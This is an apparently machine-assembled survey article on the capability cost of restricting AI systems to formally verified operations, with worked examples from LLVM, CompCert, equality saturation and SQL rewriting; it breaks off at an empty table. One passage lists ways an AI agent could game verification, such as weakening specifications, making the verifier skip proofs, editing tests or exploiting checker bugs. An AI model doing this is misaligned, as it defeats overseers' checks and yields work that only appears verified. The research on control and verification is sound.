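# The capability cost of confining AI to verified transformations

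## What it means to confine an AI to verified transformations

Confining an AI system to verified transformations means letting it carry out only operations that a separate program has first checked against a formally stated condition. The operation might be a rewrite of some code, a step in a mathematical proof, or a request to delete a file. The approach comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves. A proof covers every possible execution, not just the cases somebody thought to test, which is a large part of its appeal for AI systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Confinement also rules out some useful work, either because no formal condition captures it or because nobody manages to prove that it meets the condition.

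### Proposer, checker and gate

The arrangement has four parts. An untrusted *proposer* suggests an operation. A *specification* states formally what an acceptable operation must satisfy. A *checker*, ideally a program small enough for people to examine, accepts or rejects the proposal against the specification. A *gate* then carries out only what the checker accepted. The proposer can be a language model, a random search or an adversary, and *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) explains why. Its controller applies a proposed action only if the verifier admits it. When the verifier refuses, a trusted component supplies a repair that must pass the same verifier. No unverified step takes effect, so the guarantee holds for any source of proposals.

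Suppose a proposer suggests replacing the expression x\*2 in a program with x+x because addition is faster on some machine. The specification is that the new expression gives the same result as the old one for every x. For ordinary integers, a one-line proof covers every case. The checker accepts the proof, and the gate makes the edit.

In a real compiler, the same edit, replacing x\*2 with x+x, can be wrong. LLVM, the toolkit behind the Clang compiler for C and C++, has a value called undef that represents, for example, uninitialized memory, and each use of an undef value may produce a different number. The expression x\*2 uses x once, so its result is always even. But x+x uses x twice, and the two uses might produce 3 and 4, which add up to an odd number. LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour covers this case and classes the rewrite as incorrect unless the compiler knows that x is not undef.

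LLVM may replace code only with a *refinement* of it, meaning that for every input, the results the new code can give must be a subset of the results the old code could give. The blog post *Alive2 Part 3* explains that LLVM may therefore always turn x+x into x<<1, a left shift by one binary place that doubles x, but may not in general turn x<<1 into x+x. The two can differ when x is undefined, because each use of x may then take a different value. Since x+x uses x twice, it can give any number, while x<<1 uses x once and can give only even numbers.

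The one-line proof showed only that, under one account of what the expressions mean, the new expression can replace the old one. It did not show that x+x runs faster, that the programmer should have been doubling x at all, or that the account of meaning matches the compiler. The essay *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls a program's departure from its specification the spec-implementation gap, and a mistake in the specification itself the world-spec gap. Proof closes only the spec-implementation gap.

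Two tools, Lean and Dafny, recur throughout this field. Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which means a machine checks each step of a proof written in it. People and AI systems can search for a Lean proof with any automation they like, because every proof ends up as a term that a minimal program, the kernel, checks. Bugs in the search tools therefore do not threaten soundness, according to the Lean reference manual. Dafny is a programming language in which code includes its own specification. A programmer writes conditions that must hold before and after a function runs (for instance, that the result equals 2\*x), and Dafny's built-in verifier tries to prove that the code meets them.

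Verification always leaves something to be trusted. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro set out to verify a type checker for Lean in Lean itself, and the work uncovered one soundness bug, which has since been fixed. A proposer under pressure to succeed can also target the checker's surroundings. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which has AI agents write all the code and proofs, lists ways an agent might game the process, such as weakening a specification until it is trivial, inserting commands that make the verifier skip a proof, editing the tests, or exploiting a bug in the checker. In the doubling example, a weakened specification might require only that the new expression return an integer, so x\*3 would pass. The project therefore adds a specification to the trusted base only after a human has reviewed it.

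### Three designs

Engineers have built this arrangement in at least three ways, and evidence about one of them often does not carry over to the others.

With *rules proved once*, somebody proves in advance that a transformation is correct for all inputs, and the system then applies it without a new proof each time. Alive, a language for small LLVM rewrites, works this way. *Precondition Inference for Peephole Optimizations in LLVM* (2016) describes an Alive rule as having the form "source ⇒ target" with an optional precondition. Alive verifies the rule using two expressions for each instruction, one for the value it returns and one for the conditions under which its behaviour is well defined. During compilation, only the precondition needs testing. For example, a rule turning x\*2 into x+x needs a precondition about undef, while one turning x+x into x<<1 does not. An AI confined to a library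 of such rules chooses which to apply, where, and in what order, but it cannot make a rewrite that the library lacks.

The rules must also share one precise definition of what programs mean. *Pointers Are Complicated II* (Jung, 2020) shows that three optimizations LLVM can perform cannot all be correct, although each looks correct by itself.

With a *checked result*, by contrast, the proposer can write anything, perhaps an entire new function, and the checker compares that one output with the original. Nobody has to prove anything about how the proposer works. Alive2, a successor to Alive, does this for pairs of LLVM functions and can return a counterexample where refinement fails. For example, if the original function returns numbers from 0 to 15 and its replacement returns numbers from 9 to 16, Alive2 identifies 16 as the counterexample. Compiler researchers call this method translation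 validation, and *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) is a recent attempt to automate it. The method lets the proposer find replacements for x\*2 that no rule library contains, but every output needs its own check, and a correct output is discarded if the checker can't verify it.

The remaining design checks *actions against a safety policy*. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verify the software layer through which an AI agent acts on the world. They model the AI in Dafny as a procedure with no body, whose return value may be any action the interface offers. The proof must show that the layer follows the policy for every sequence of actions, so it holds for any model. They did this for PocketFlow, a minimalist agent framework. The method covers policies that can be expressed in terms of the action, its arguments and the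 state of the system, such as bans on unauthorized network traffic or destructive file operations. It does not cover truthfulness or any effect that bypasses the interface, including one that exploits a bug in the operating system.

A policy guarantee covers only compliance, and an agent can comply while doing useless work. Suppose the policy lets a coding agent edit one particular file. An agent that replaces x\*2 with x\*3 in that file complies, and so does an agent that does nothing. Under the other two designs, the proof concerns the output itself, so code that doubles a number is guaranteed to keep doubling it. A policy guarantee doesn't cover the output, so a perfect compliance record is no evidence of how well the agent did its job, and someone has to measure that separately.

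### Why a sound checker refuses correct work

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts anything incorrect and *complete* if it never rejects anything correct. Either property is easy to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Safety requires soundness, and designers routinely sacrifice completeness to keep it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* states that rejecting a correct certificate "costs coverage, never soundness".

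The doubling example already contains a false rejection, meaning a correct operation that the checker refuses. Replacing x\*2 with x+x is correct wherever x cannot be undef. LLVM has a static analysis that tries to prove this of a given value, but according to *Alive2 Part 3* it is necessarily conservative and succeeds only under restricted circumstances. When it fails on a value that could never be undef, a sound checker has to reject a correct edit. LLVM's freeze instruction can make the rewrite valid by fixing an undef value to a single arbitrary number, but the code may then be slightly worse because the compiler may have to hold that number in a register it could have used for something else.

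A better analysis would handle more of these cases, but no analysis can handle all of them. This follows from Rice's theorem, a classical result in the theory of computation. Under the theorem, no program can always correctly answer a yes-or-no question about the behaviour of arbitrary programs, unless the answer is the same for every program. The answer to "Does this code always return twice its input?" differs between programs, so the theorem applies to it.

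Even a replacement for x\*2 can be hard to verify. Suppose x is a whole number of any size, and the replacement first tests whether every even number from 4 up to x is the sum of two primes. If so, it returns x+x; if not, it returns 1. This code is equivalent to x\*2 exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is. Any feasible test will pass, since mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses the same conjecture to construct a program whose safety nobody can currently certify. Suppose instead that the replacement runs some other program for x steps, then returns 1 if that program has finished and x+x if it hasn't. The replacement is then equivalent to x\*2 exactly if the other program never finishes. A checker that always judged such replacements correctly would solve the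 halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. A sound checker that always delivers a verdict must therefore reject some correct replacements, and unlimited time to look for proofs does not remove the problem.

Pérez-Acle makes this more precise for rules of the form "never perform the forbidden operation". For any sound certification method with an n-bit verifier, there is a safe program of about n bits that the method cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that method and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound method cannot issue this certificate, because the program would then be unsafe. The program therefore never performs the operation, so it is safe but uncertified.

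Real computers are finite, which makes verification possible in principle but not always practical. If x is a 32-bit number, it has about four billion ordinary values plus LLVM's special ones, and a machine can check them all. Similarly, any question about what a program does within a time limit can be answered by running it until the limit expires. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must run for essentially the whole limit on some programs, and for programs with m bits of memory the work can reach the order of 2^m steps.

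These are all worst-case results. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, which include 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction appeared in adversarial cases rather than typical ones, though random programs are a poor stand-in for the ones people want written. Still, the theorems establish only that a sound general checker makes some false rejections, not whether those rejections exclude a negligible share of the useful work or most of it.

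### The safety case and the alignment tax

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the most ambitious case for accepting such losses. It starts from the fact that proofs can be extremely hard to find yet easy to check. A verifier for MetaMath, another formal proof system, takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of its input. However intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot prove a falsehood, so people can check its proofs without knowing anything about its aims. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose that powerful AI systems produce *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's work in the 1990s, in which each program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Hardware would run only such code. The AI may write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker", and humans, with AI assistance, keep control of the specification.

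In *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification*, Adam Chlipala points out that a specification can block attacks its writer never imagined. Suppose a proof shows that an internet service only ever outputs positive numbers. An attacker who could inject code into the service could make it output zero, so the proof rules out code injection without mentioning it. Chlipala concedes that the tasks people hand to a superintelligence may "defy concise specification".

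A gate can act only on proofs that someone has found, so it may reject a safe system, losing its usefulness without any gain in safety. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that because even the largest computer has finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof must be one that somebody can violate. That may hold in principle, but it doesn't show that a system without a known proof is unsafe. The exponential bound above means that a proof can exist and still be infeasible to find.

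They write that "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit" if verified conventional software replaced neural networks and replicated what they do. They argue that neural networks owe their power to how they learn, and that ordinary code can run an algorithm just as efficiently once somebody has discovered it. This claim depends mostly on the replication, which requires someone to extract the algorithm from the network, specify what it should do and prove that it does so. They also say that humanity should be willing to accept inconvenience and possibly great expense for provable safety, which is slightly at odds with their prediction that performance will not suffer.

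AI safety researchers call this kind of sacrifice an *alignment tax*, meaning what developers give up by making an AI system safe rather than building an unsafe alternative. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts money, developer time, computing power and lost performance. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and its popularity to Paul Christiano, both early writers on AI alignment. The tax can range from nothing, in which case there is no reason to skip safety, to all of the system's performance, in which case the choice is between an unsafe system and no benefit from AI at all.

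Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, distinguishes three such taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: worse performance, development effort, and delayed deployment. The performance tax can be negative, since training a model to be better aligned has sometimes raised its benchmark scores. The tolerable tax depends on the setting. Leike thinks even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model in a competitive market, while AI systems doing alignment research might in some circumstances tolerate a tax of ten or a hundred times the original cost.

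Confining an AI to verified transformations mostly imposes what Leike calls a performance tax, but it also rules out some tasks entirely because nobody can state or check them. The loss is tiny when the task is replacing x\*2. For an AI system that writes software, proves theorems or runs errands on the internet, it is much less clear how many tasks the checker rules out, how much worse the system does on the rest, and whether an AI that is better at finding proofs recovers most of the lost capability.

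## How the loss in coverage and performance is measured

Measuring the capability lost to confinement means comparing the restricted AI system with a *free system*, ideally the same system without the restriction. The restricted system's *coverage* is the share of tasks it can attempt, and its *per-task loss* is how much worse it does than the free system on those tasks.

### Adding up the cost

Counted in solved tasks, the capability cost is:

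> capability cost = (uncovered tasks the free system solves) + (covered tasks the free system solves − covered tasks the restricted system solves)

An uncovered task adds to the cost only if the free system would have solved it.

Suppose an unrestricted system attempts 100 tasks and solves 80. A restricted system can attempt only 60 of them and solves 50, while the unrestricted system solves 52 of the same 60. The capability cost is 30 tasks, or 37.5% of the 80 that the unrestricted system solves. Lost coverage accounts for 28 of those 30 tasks, and worse performance on the tasks both systems can attempt accounts for the other 2.

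A full account adds the cost of running the restriction and subtracts the harm it prevents:

> net cost = capability cost + checking time + human labour − w × (unnoticed errors prevented)

Here w is the number of solved tasks that offset one unnoticed error, and checking time and labour are also measured in solved tasks. If both are negligible and the restricted system makes no unnoticed errors, the net cost is 30 − 10w. The two systems tie at w = 3. Above that, the restricted system is better even though it solves 30 fewer tasks.

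The tie reflects the reliability of the free system's extra answers. The free system delivers 90 answers and the restricted system 50, a net gain of 40, of which 30 are right and 10 are wrong. The extra answers are therefore 75% reliable, and are worth having only for someone who can accept that reliability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for testing language models, under which a model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident and loses t/(1−t) points for a mistake. The penalty is 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%.

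Choosing w is hard. TruthRL, a training method described in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), uses a penalty of 1, which makes answering worthwhile at any confidence above 50%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Research on classifiers that may decline to answer has the same difficulty. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the standard model to Chow (1970), which requires a penalty for declining, and notes that this is hard to set when the losses from declining and from erring are in different units. As an alternative, it describes reporting both the expected loss from errors among accepted answers and the share of answers accepted. For a confined system, reporting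 the break-even w seems most useful, because a reader can then judge whether an unnoticed error in, say, a payment system outweighs three successes.

Labour raises the break-even point. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), published verification projects often need 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code, and large ones often take years of expert effort. In the invented example, if labour and checking count as much as losing 5 solved tasks, the break-even point moves from w = 3 to w = 3.5. The number of uses also matters, because the work of proving a rule once is spread over every later use.

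The restricted system can also make unnoticed errors when its specification is wrong. Suppose it makes 4 of them on the covered tasks it fails to solve. The restriction then prevents only 6 errors, and the tie moves to w = 5. *Spec-Harness* (2026) suggests this is a realistic worry when language models write the specifications. The best configuration of SpecGen, a specification-writing tool, produced specifications that passed the verifier on 68% of the tasks in one benchmark, but they met the threshold for adequacy on only 44%. Another method "verified" 38.5% of a different benchmark by returning every program without a specification, so there was nothing to prove.

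### Switching only the restriction

A fair comparison uses the same model, tasks and budget, and changes only the restriction. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) compared four defences that protect an AI agent's long-term memory from planted text in this way, keeping the model, memory system, questions and judge fixed. These defences are filters without proofs, so the accuracy they lose is little guide to the loss from verified transformations, but the method can be used for them too. An earlier version of the study ran one defence on a different model from the baseline and reported a loss of 4.4 percentage points of accuracy. The change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the remaining 1.5 were indistinguishable from zero.

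Small losses are easy to confuse with noise. The undefended agent's accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 80.0% across the five test conversations, so Bhowmik compared the systems question by question and ran each condition three times. Even so, a defence that never blocked anything appeared to change accuracy on one conversation by 9 points. The final estimates had margins of error between 2.4 and 4.6 points. An experiment of that size would not reliably detect the per-task loss in the invented example, which was 2 tasks in 60.

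Accuracy can also stay level while the checker makes many false rejections. One of Bhowmik's defences withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and a blind audit of 50 sampled removals found that the content justified only 2. Accuracy didn't measurably change, perhaps because the agent could often answer without the missing memory. On tasks that need every piece of information, the same rate of false rejection could substantially reduce accuracy, so the rate is worth reporting separately.

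When systems are compared on the same budget, that budget has to include the checking. Bhowmik counted tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and found an overhead of 4.5% with all four defences running. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) also counts delay and API fees. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggests expressing a performance loss as the extra computation a system needs to get back to its original score. By this measure, a system that must always generate two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. The measure works well for per-task loss but not for coverage loss, because no amount of computation lets a system attempt a task that the restriction excludes.

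### What distorts the comparison

Benchmarks for verified work often contain only tasks that somebody has already formalized, which hides the coverage loss. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) collects 12,504 tasks in which a model must write a program and prove that it meets a given specification. Some are verified programs with the code and proofs removed, and others are ordinary programming exercises with a formal specification added. Such a benchmark can measure per-task loss, but its coverage is 100% by construction. If it were drawn from the 60 covered tasks in the invented example, it would show a loss of 2 tasks in 52, or under 4%, although the true loss is 37.5%.

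A benchmark's tasks can also happen to suit a restriction. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used security benchmark for agents, require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, so a defence that fixes the plan in advance loses little on it. On their own 60 tasks, all of which need replanning, a model using CaMeL, a defence of this kind, completes none, while the same model completes 53% without a defence. But they chose the tasks for that property, so this figure isn't representative either. The loss in ordinary use depends on how often people's requests need replanning, which neither benchmark measures.

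An average can hide the loss of a whole type of task. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), which tests attacks on agents' memory, therefore reports success rates for seven classes of capability and gives both the arithmetic and the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean falls sharply when the score in any one class is low. If an agent scores 90% in six classes and 10% in the seventh, the arithmetic mean is 79% and the harmonic mean is 42%. Neither mean is weighted by how often users need each class.

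Measurements can overstate the loss caused by the restriction when a model doesn't know the formal language well. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) gave models the same problems in prose and in Lean, and some that wrote many correct prose proofs wrote almost none in Lean. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking did worse than GLM-5.1 in prose and better in Lean, which suggests that part of the gap comes from how well a model knows Lean and its mathematical library. *ProofBridge* (2025) also notes that Lean's versions are not backward compatible, so a model may have learned code that the current version rejects. Users lose performance to this unfamiliarity today, but more training could remove it without any change to the restriction. For programs, one could separate the effect of the language from that of verification by also testing models on writing Dafny code without proofs. The drop from Python to unproved Dafny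 would measure the loss from the language, and any further drop when proofs are required would measure the loss from verification.

Giving the confined system more attempts has the opposite effect, making the loss look smaller. *MA-ProofBench* allowed 32 attempts at each problem in Lean and one in prose. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 81% chance of at least one success in 32. A checker identifies the correct attempt, so the model can use it. A free system that writes 32 answers still has to decide which one to deliver. A fairer comparison would give both systems the same total computation and require one answer from each, letting the free system spend its share on tests, votes or rounds of revision.

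The measured capability cost also depends on how the free system is graded. *MA-ProofBench* used another language model, GPT-5.5, to judge the prose proofs, while Lean checked the formal ones exactly. SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, accepts a patch if it passes a set of unit tests. If the tests in the invented example missed all 10 errors, the free system would appear to solve 90 tasks, and the capability cost would appear to be 40 in 90, or 44%. Even accurate grading usually sets w to zero. Nine of ten popular benchmarks examined in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* give no credit for "I don't know", so a system that withholds a wrong answer scores no better than one that delivers it.

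Finally, a restricted system may seem to lose little capability because it hands the tasks its checker doesn't cover to the free system. Suppose 7 of the free system's 10 unnoticed errors are on those tasks. With this fallback, the restricted system solves 50 + 28 = 78 tasks and makes 7 unnoticed errors. The capability cost drops from 37.5% to 2.5%, but most of the errors are back. The table gives each arrangement's solved tasks minus w for each unnoticed error.

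| Cost of an unnoticed error (w) | Free | Restricted | Restricted, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 50 | 78 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 71 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 57 |
| 9 | −10 | 50 | 15 |

Fallback can be a sensible compromise when errors do moderate harm, but it is the wrong choice when a single error could be disastrous. It would be misleading to report fallback's small loss in capability alongside the strict version's guarantee. Falling back after a failed check is even riskier, because the outputs a checker rejects probably have a higher error rate than outputs in general.

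Some systems have no fallback, such as the agent in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which aborts when an action violates its policy. Others ask a person. Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so they told the agents to finish every task without asking. This makes the scores comparable, but it leaves out tasks that a restricted agent could complete with a few seconds of human help.

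### Estimating how much work a checker can cover

A coverage figure depends on what counts as a task. *SpecSyn* (2026) reports that its tool proved 1,022 of 1,421 verification targets, or 72%. Each target was a property that somebody had already stated formally, so the figure doesn't account for requirements that nobody wrote down. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes measures that track a classifier's accuracy as it declines to answer more or fewer cases. A confined system could produce a similar curve by varying the time it spends looking for proofs. These measures have a similar gap, because they assume that the test data represent the cases the system will meet in use.

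Another approach is to classify tasks by their structure. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* considers a policy under which an agent may choose its actions only on the basis of trusted information. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails as a Slack message, the agent can comply by passing them along without reading them. It breaks the policy if it reads them before deciding to send the message, because they might contain planted instructions. If the user wants a summary, the agent can comply by having a separate, isolated model write it. Coverage depends on the agent's design as well as the policy. The classification doesn't measure how common each kind of task is.

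Practitioners' judgement gives a rougher guide to coverage. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a survey with 29 participants, respondents considered verification most applicable where requirements are well defined and the code is stable and self-contained. This indicates which tasks a checker is likely to cover, but not what share of all tasks they make up. Coverage also depends on the specification language. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) names several specification tools that cannot express probabilistic requirements, such as "the alarm must sound within one second in 99.9% of cases", and extends another language, FRETISH, to express them.

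The broadest numbers come from Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), who asked in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* which tasks an AI system could learn through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They had a language model rate 17,951 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The model classed 43.9% of the scored tasks as needing a physical body and rated the rest from 1 to 10 on how well someone could verify the result, with 10 meaning a fully deterministic check by a program. The average was 5.2. Three-quarters of these non-physical tasks scored 7 or below, so at most about 14% of all scored tasks reached 8 or higher.

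Even 14% may be too high for exact checking, because the instructions gave credit for AI judges and for methods that might plausibly exist within five years. But a task with a low score may contain parts that a program could check. The ratings are also per task and don't account for hours of work. Three models largely agreed on which tasks were more suitable for reinforcement learning but disagreed about how suitable they were. On a 0–100 index combining verification with seven other criteria, the non-physical tasks averaged 52 with two of the models and 60 with the third. This difference matters little for ranking occupations, but it matters for estimating coverage, which depends on the absolute level.

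A more direct method is to draw tasks from real work first and then try to formalize them. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) partly follows this method. The researchers used O\*NET to identify common work skills, designed tasks around them, and wrote a program to evaluate the result of each. But they could choose versions of the tasks that a program can grade, so the finished set can't be used to estimate how much work is hard to grade. To estimate coverage, researchers would have to take a random sample of tasks, give specialists a fixed time to specify each one, and report the share of all sampled tasks that they specified successfully. With 60 successes in 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, which is several times larger than the per-task loss in the invented example.

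## Program optimizers that apply only rewrite rules proved correct

A program optimizer takes a program and returns a faster one that does the same thing. An optimizer restricted to proven rules still has complete coverage, because it can return any program unchanged. The capability cost is therefore per-task loss, meaning here that the output runs more slowly than it could.

### What a rule set can reach

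A program is *reachable* from a program p if applying some sequence of the rules to p produces it. If every rule is correct, every reachable program is equivalent to p. But some programs equivalent to p may not be reachable, and the fastest equivalent program may be one of them.

Take the expression (x·2)/2, where x is a real number, and four rules:

- doubling: a·2 → a+a
- regrouping: (a·b)/c → a·(b/c), if c is not 0
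- cancelling: c/c → 1, if c is not 0
- dropping one: a·1 → a

Suppose a division takes 20 units of compute, a multiplication takes 4, and each use of a variable or constant takes 1. The original expression takes 27 units. Regrouping it gives x·(2/2), which also takes 27. Cancelling then gives x·1, which takes 6, and dropping the multiplication by 1 leaves x, which takes 1.

Without the regrouping rule, only the doubling rule still applies, and it produces (x+x)/2, which has a cost of 24. The optimizer can reach no other expression, however long it runs, so it returns one with 24 times the cost of the best equivalent.

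An optimizer with all four rules can also get stuck at 24. If it always takes the step that saves the most, it starts with doubling, because regrouping saves nothing at first. This produces (x+x)/2, and no rule applies to that, so it stops. In this case a better search would find x.

There is one more way to lose speed, which is to insist on exact equivalence when the user would accept something slightly different, such as an answer correct to six digits. If T is running time, the whole loss is a product:

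> T(found) / T(best acceptable) = [T(found) / T(best reachable)] × [T(best reachable) / T(best equivalent)] × [T(best equivalent) / T(best acceptable)]

The factors on the right, each at least 1, measure the losses from limited search, missing rules and the demand for exact equivalence. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for finding the best equivalent program, so researchers usually compare a rule-bound optimizer with another optimizer and have to infer which factor explains the difference in performance.

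### Equality saturation

*Equality saturation* is a search method that avoids the problem of taking doubling first. It keeps every expression it finds, so the order in which it applies the rules matters much less. It stores the expressions in an *e-graph*, which groups those known to be equal into classes. Each operation in the graph takes classes as its inputs instead of particular expressions, so one stored division can represent many different divisions.

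For (x·2)/2, the method works as follows:

1. **Build the e-graph.** It starts with four classes, one each for x, 2, x·2 and the whole expression.
2. **Apply all the rules.** Doubling adds x+x to the class that holds x·2. Regrouping adds x·(2/2) to the class of the whole expression. In the next round, cancelling puts 1 in the same class as 2/2, so x·(2/2) now also stands for x·1. Dropping the one then merges the class of the whole expression with the class of x. Another round adds nothing new, and the graph is *saturated*.
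3. **Extract the cheapest program.** The optimizer picks one member of each class it needs, so as to minimize the total cost. Here it picks x.

Without the regrouping rule, the graph saturates sooner, and the best program in it is (x+x)/2. Saturation can remove the loss caused by a limited search, but not the loss caused by a missing rule. On larger programs, the graph may also reach a time or memory limit before it saturates, leaving out some programs that the rules could reach.

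*Unleashing the Power of Equality Saturation for Tensor Program Superoptimization* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to tensor programs, the computations on large arrays of numbers that make up neural networks. Its optimizer, EquiForge, has 120 rules. Twenty-one are ordinary algebra, such as replacing AB + AC with A(B+C), which needs one matrix multiplication instead of two. Most of the others describe ways to split a computation into tiles that a graphics processor (GPU) can work on in parallel, and to carry that split through neighbouring operations.

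EquiForge beat the fastest competing system in 18 of 21 test configurations. The geometric mean speedup across all 21 was 1.32×, and the largest was 2.74×. The largest came from a simple rule that moves the scaling of a matrix's rows from before a matrix multiplication to after it. The new order let EquiForge combine several operations in one GPU program, or kernel, without writing intermediate results to memory.

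Attention, the operation by which a language model weighs earlier parts of a text, needs a sum of terms exp(x − m), where m is the largest x. A naive program can't start the sum until it has seen every x. A more elaborate rule, the repair rule, lets the program start by using the largest value so far, s, in place of m. If a larger value s′ turns up, the program multiplies the running sum by exp(s − s′), which corrects every earlier term. With this rule and the tiling rules, EquiForge derived kernels in the style of FlashAttention, a famous optimized attention program, from the plain mathematical definition of attention. No sequence of the other rules could have produced these kernels.

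These speedups show that a rule-bound optimizer can outperform competitors, including one that searches without fixed rules. They do not measure how much the restriction reduces performance, because EquiForge has no unrestricted version to compare with. When a model processes a whole prompt at once, EquiForge's attention kernels were 3–6% slower than FlashAttention. The reference attention kernel for Triton, EquiForge's output language, was slower by a similar amount, so the rules probably did not cause the gap.

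The e-graph for a small normalization benchmark held 296 operations and saturated in under a tenth of a second, whereas the one for attention over a whole prompt held 65,283 and took 29 minutes to saturate, followed by 15 minutes of extraction. EquiForge therefore discards near-duplicate candidates before completing them, which cut the number of partial programs it had to expand by a factor of up to 2,465. It also divides larger programs into pieces and optimizes each separately, within a budget of four hours for search and tuning. This speeds up the search but may miss rewrites that span two pieces.

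An extractor can also fail to choose a good program that is in the graph. On one benchmark, a version with two kernels was 1.28× faster than the single-kernel version, which had seemed the natural choice because it avoided storing intermediate results. An extractor that preferred fewer kernels would have missed the faster version.

Language models can choose the steps, but they are limited to the list they choose from. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Step-TP* that existing training datasets for this task concentrate on simple transformations, such as splitting loops, and largely omit mathematical ones, such as the running-sum trick above. They therefore built a dataset with a wider variety of steps.

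### A compiler with a proof for every optimization

CompCert, a C compiler for safety-critical software, is the best-known optimizer confined to proven transformations. Its developers used the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) to prove that whenever CompCert produces machine code without reporting an error, the code behaves in a way the source program allows. The proof has one part for each of the compiler's 15 passes. It covers inputs, outputs and whether the program terminates, but not running time or memory use.

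According to CompCert's manual, its code generally runs about twice as fast as unoptimized code from GCC, a widely used compiler with no such proof, and about 10% slower than GCC's code at -O1, the first level of optimization. The manual's graphs show this for GCC 11 on a 64-bit ARM processor. In an older comparison on CompCert's website, against GCC 4 on an IBM Power7, CompCert's code was about 10% slower than GCC's at -O1, 15% slower at -O2 and 20% slower at -O3. The difference is larger for programs that do many matrix computations, because CompCert lacks aggressive loop optimizations.

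GCC and CompCert differ in much more than the restriction to verified transformations. Different teams built them, so part of the gap in these comparisons may reflect how much engineering each has received. Still, missing transformations explain a good deal of it. According to *Formally Verifying Optimizations with Block Simulations*, CompCert lacked some optimizations that GCC performs even at -O1, because it was hard to develop efficient versions together with their proofs. One is strength reduction, which replaces slow operations with faster ones, such as a multiplication inside a loop with repeated addition.

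CompCert recovers some of the lost speed of its compiled code by checking the results of some optimizations each time they run, instead of proving their rules correct in advance. For these optimizations, only the checker needs a proof. *Formally Verified Superblock Scheduling* uses this method to reorder instructions, even across branches, while preserving CompCert's overall proof. *Formally Verifying Optimizations with Block Simulations* extends it to many more optimizations.

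A rule can also be missing because nobody anticipated a particular kind of code. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes control software for nuclear plants in which a generator writes the C code. The generator turns every signal into a small C structure, so the program spends much of its time copying structures. CompCert and Chamois-CompCert, a version with more aggressive optimizations, both handled these copies as built-in operations that their optimizations left unchanged. The developers of Chamois-CompCert then added improvements for this pattern.

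Whether CompCert's compiled code counts as slow depends on the compiler setup it replaces. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) says that CompCert's moderate optimization puts off people who write less critical embedded software. In avionics, though, developers often disable almost all compiler optimizations to make certification easier, and CompCert produces faster code than compilers used this way. On its page *Formally verified compilation*, AbsInt, which sells CompCert, quotes a customer, MTU Friedrichshafen, that calculated a worst-case processor load about 28% lower than with its conventional compiler. A seller's testimonial is weak evidence of the typical gain, but an improvement is plausible given the comparison with unoptimized GCC.

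Restricting a compiler to verified optimizations can make the compiled code slower but also more reliable. The manual for CompCert, a verified C compiler, cites a study that used randomly generated C programs to look for compiler bugs. The study reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. Six years of processor time revealed no such error in the parts of CompCert that perform optimizations.

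### Database queries, with and without fixed rules

Database systems also try to rewrite a user's query, written in the language SQL, as an equivalent query that runs faster. *QUITE* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that choose from fixed rules with language models that may write any query.

Two of the rule-bound systems also use language models. In *LLM-R2* (2024), the model receives a query, a set of rules and an example of a successful rewrite. It outputs a list of rules, which the system applies in order. In *R-Bot* (2024), the model selects and arranges the rules step by step, using rule specifications and retrieved questions and answers about query rewriting.

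QUITE has no fixed list of rules. Several language-model agents propose a rewritten query and revise it using the database's cost estimates. A formal tool then tries to prove that the new query is equivalent to the original. If the tool can't decide, a language model judges the equivalence, so QUITE can accept a rewrite that hasn't been proved correct. The table gives mean running times in seconds, with each query capped at 300. For the rule-bound systems and the single model agents, it shows the best result from each group on each benchmark.

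| Benchmark | Original queries | Best rule-bound system | Best single agent | QUITE, rewriting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
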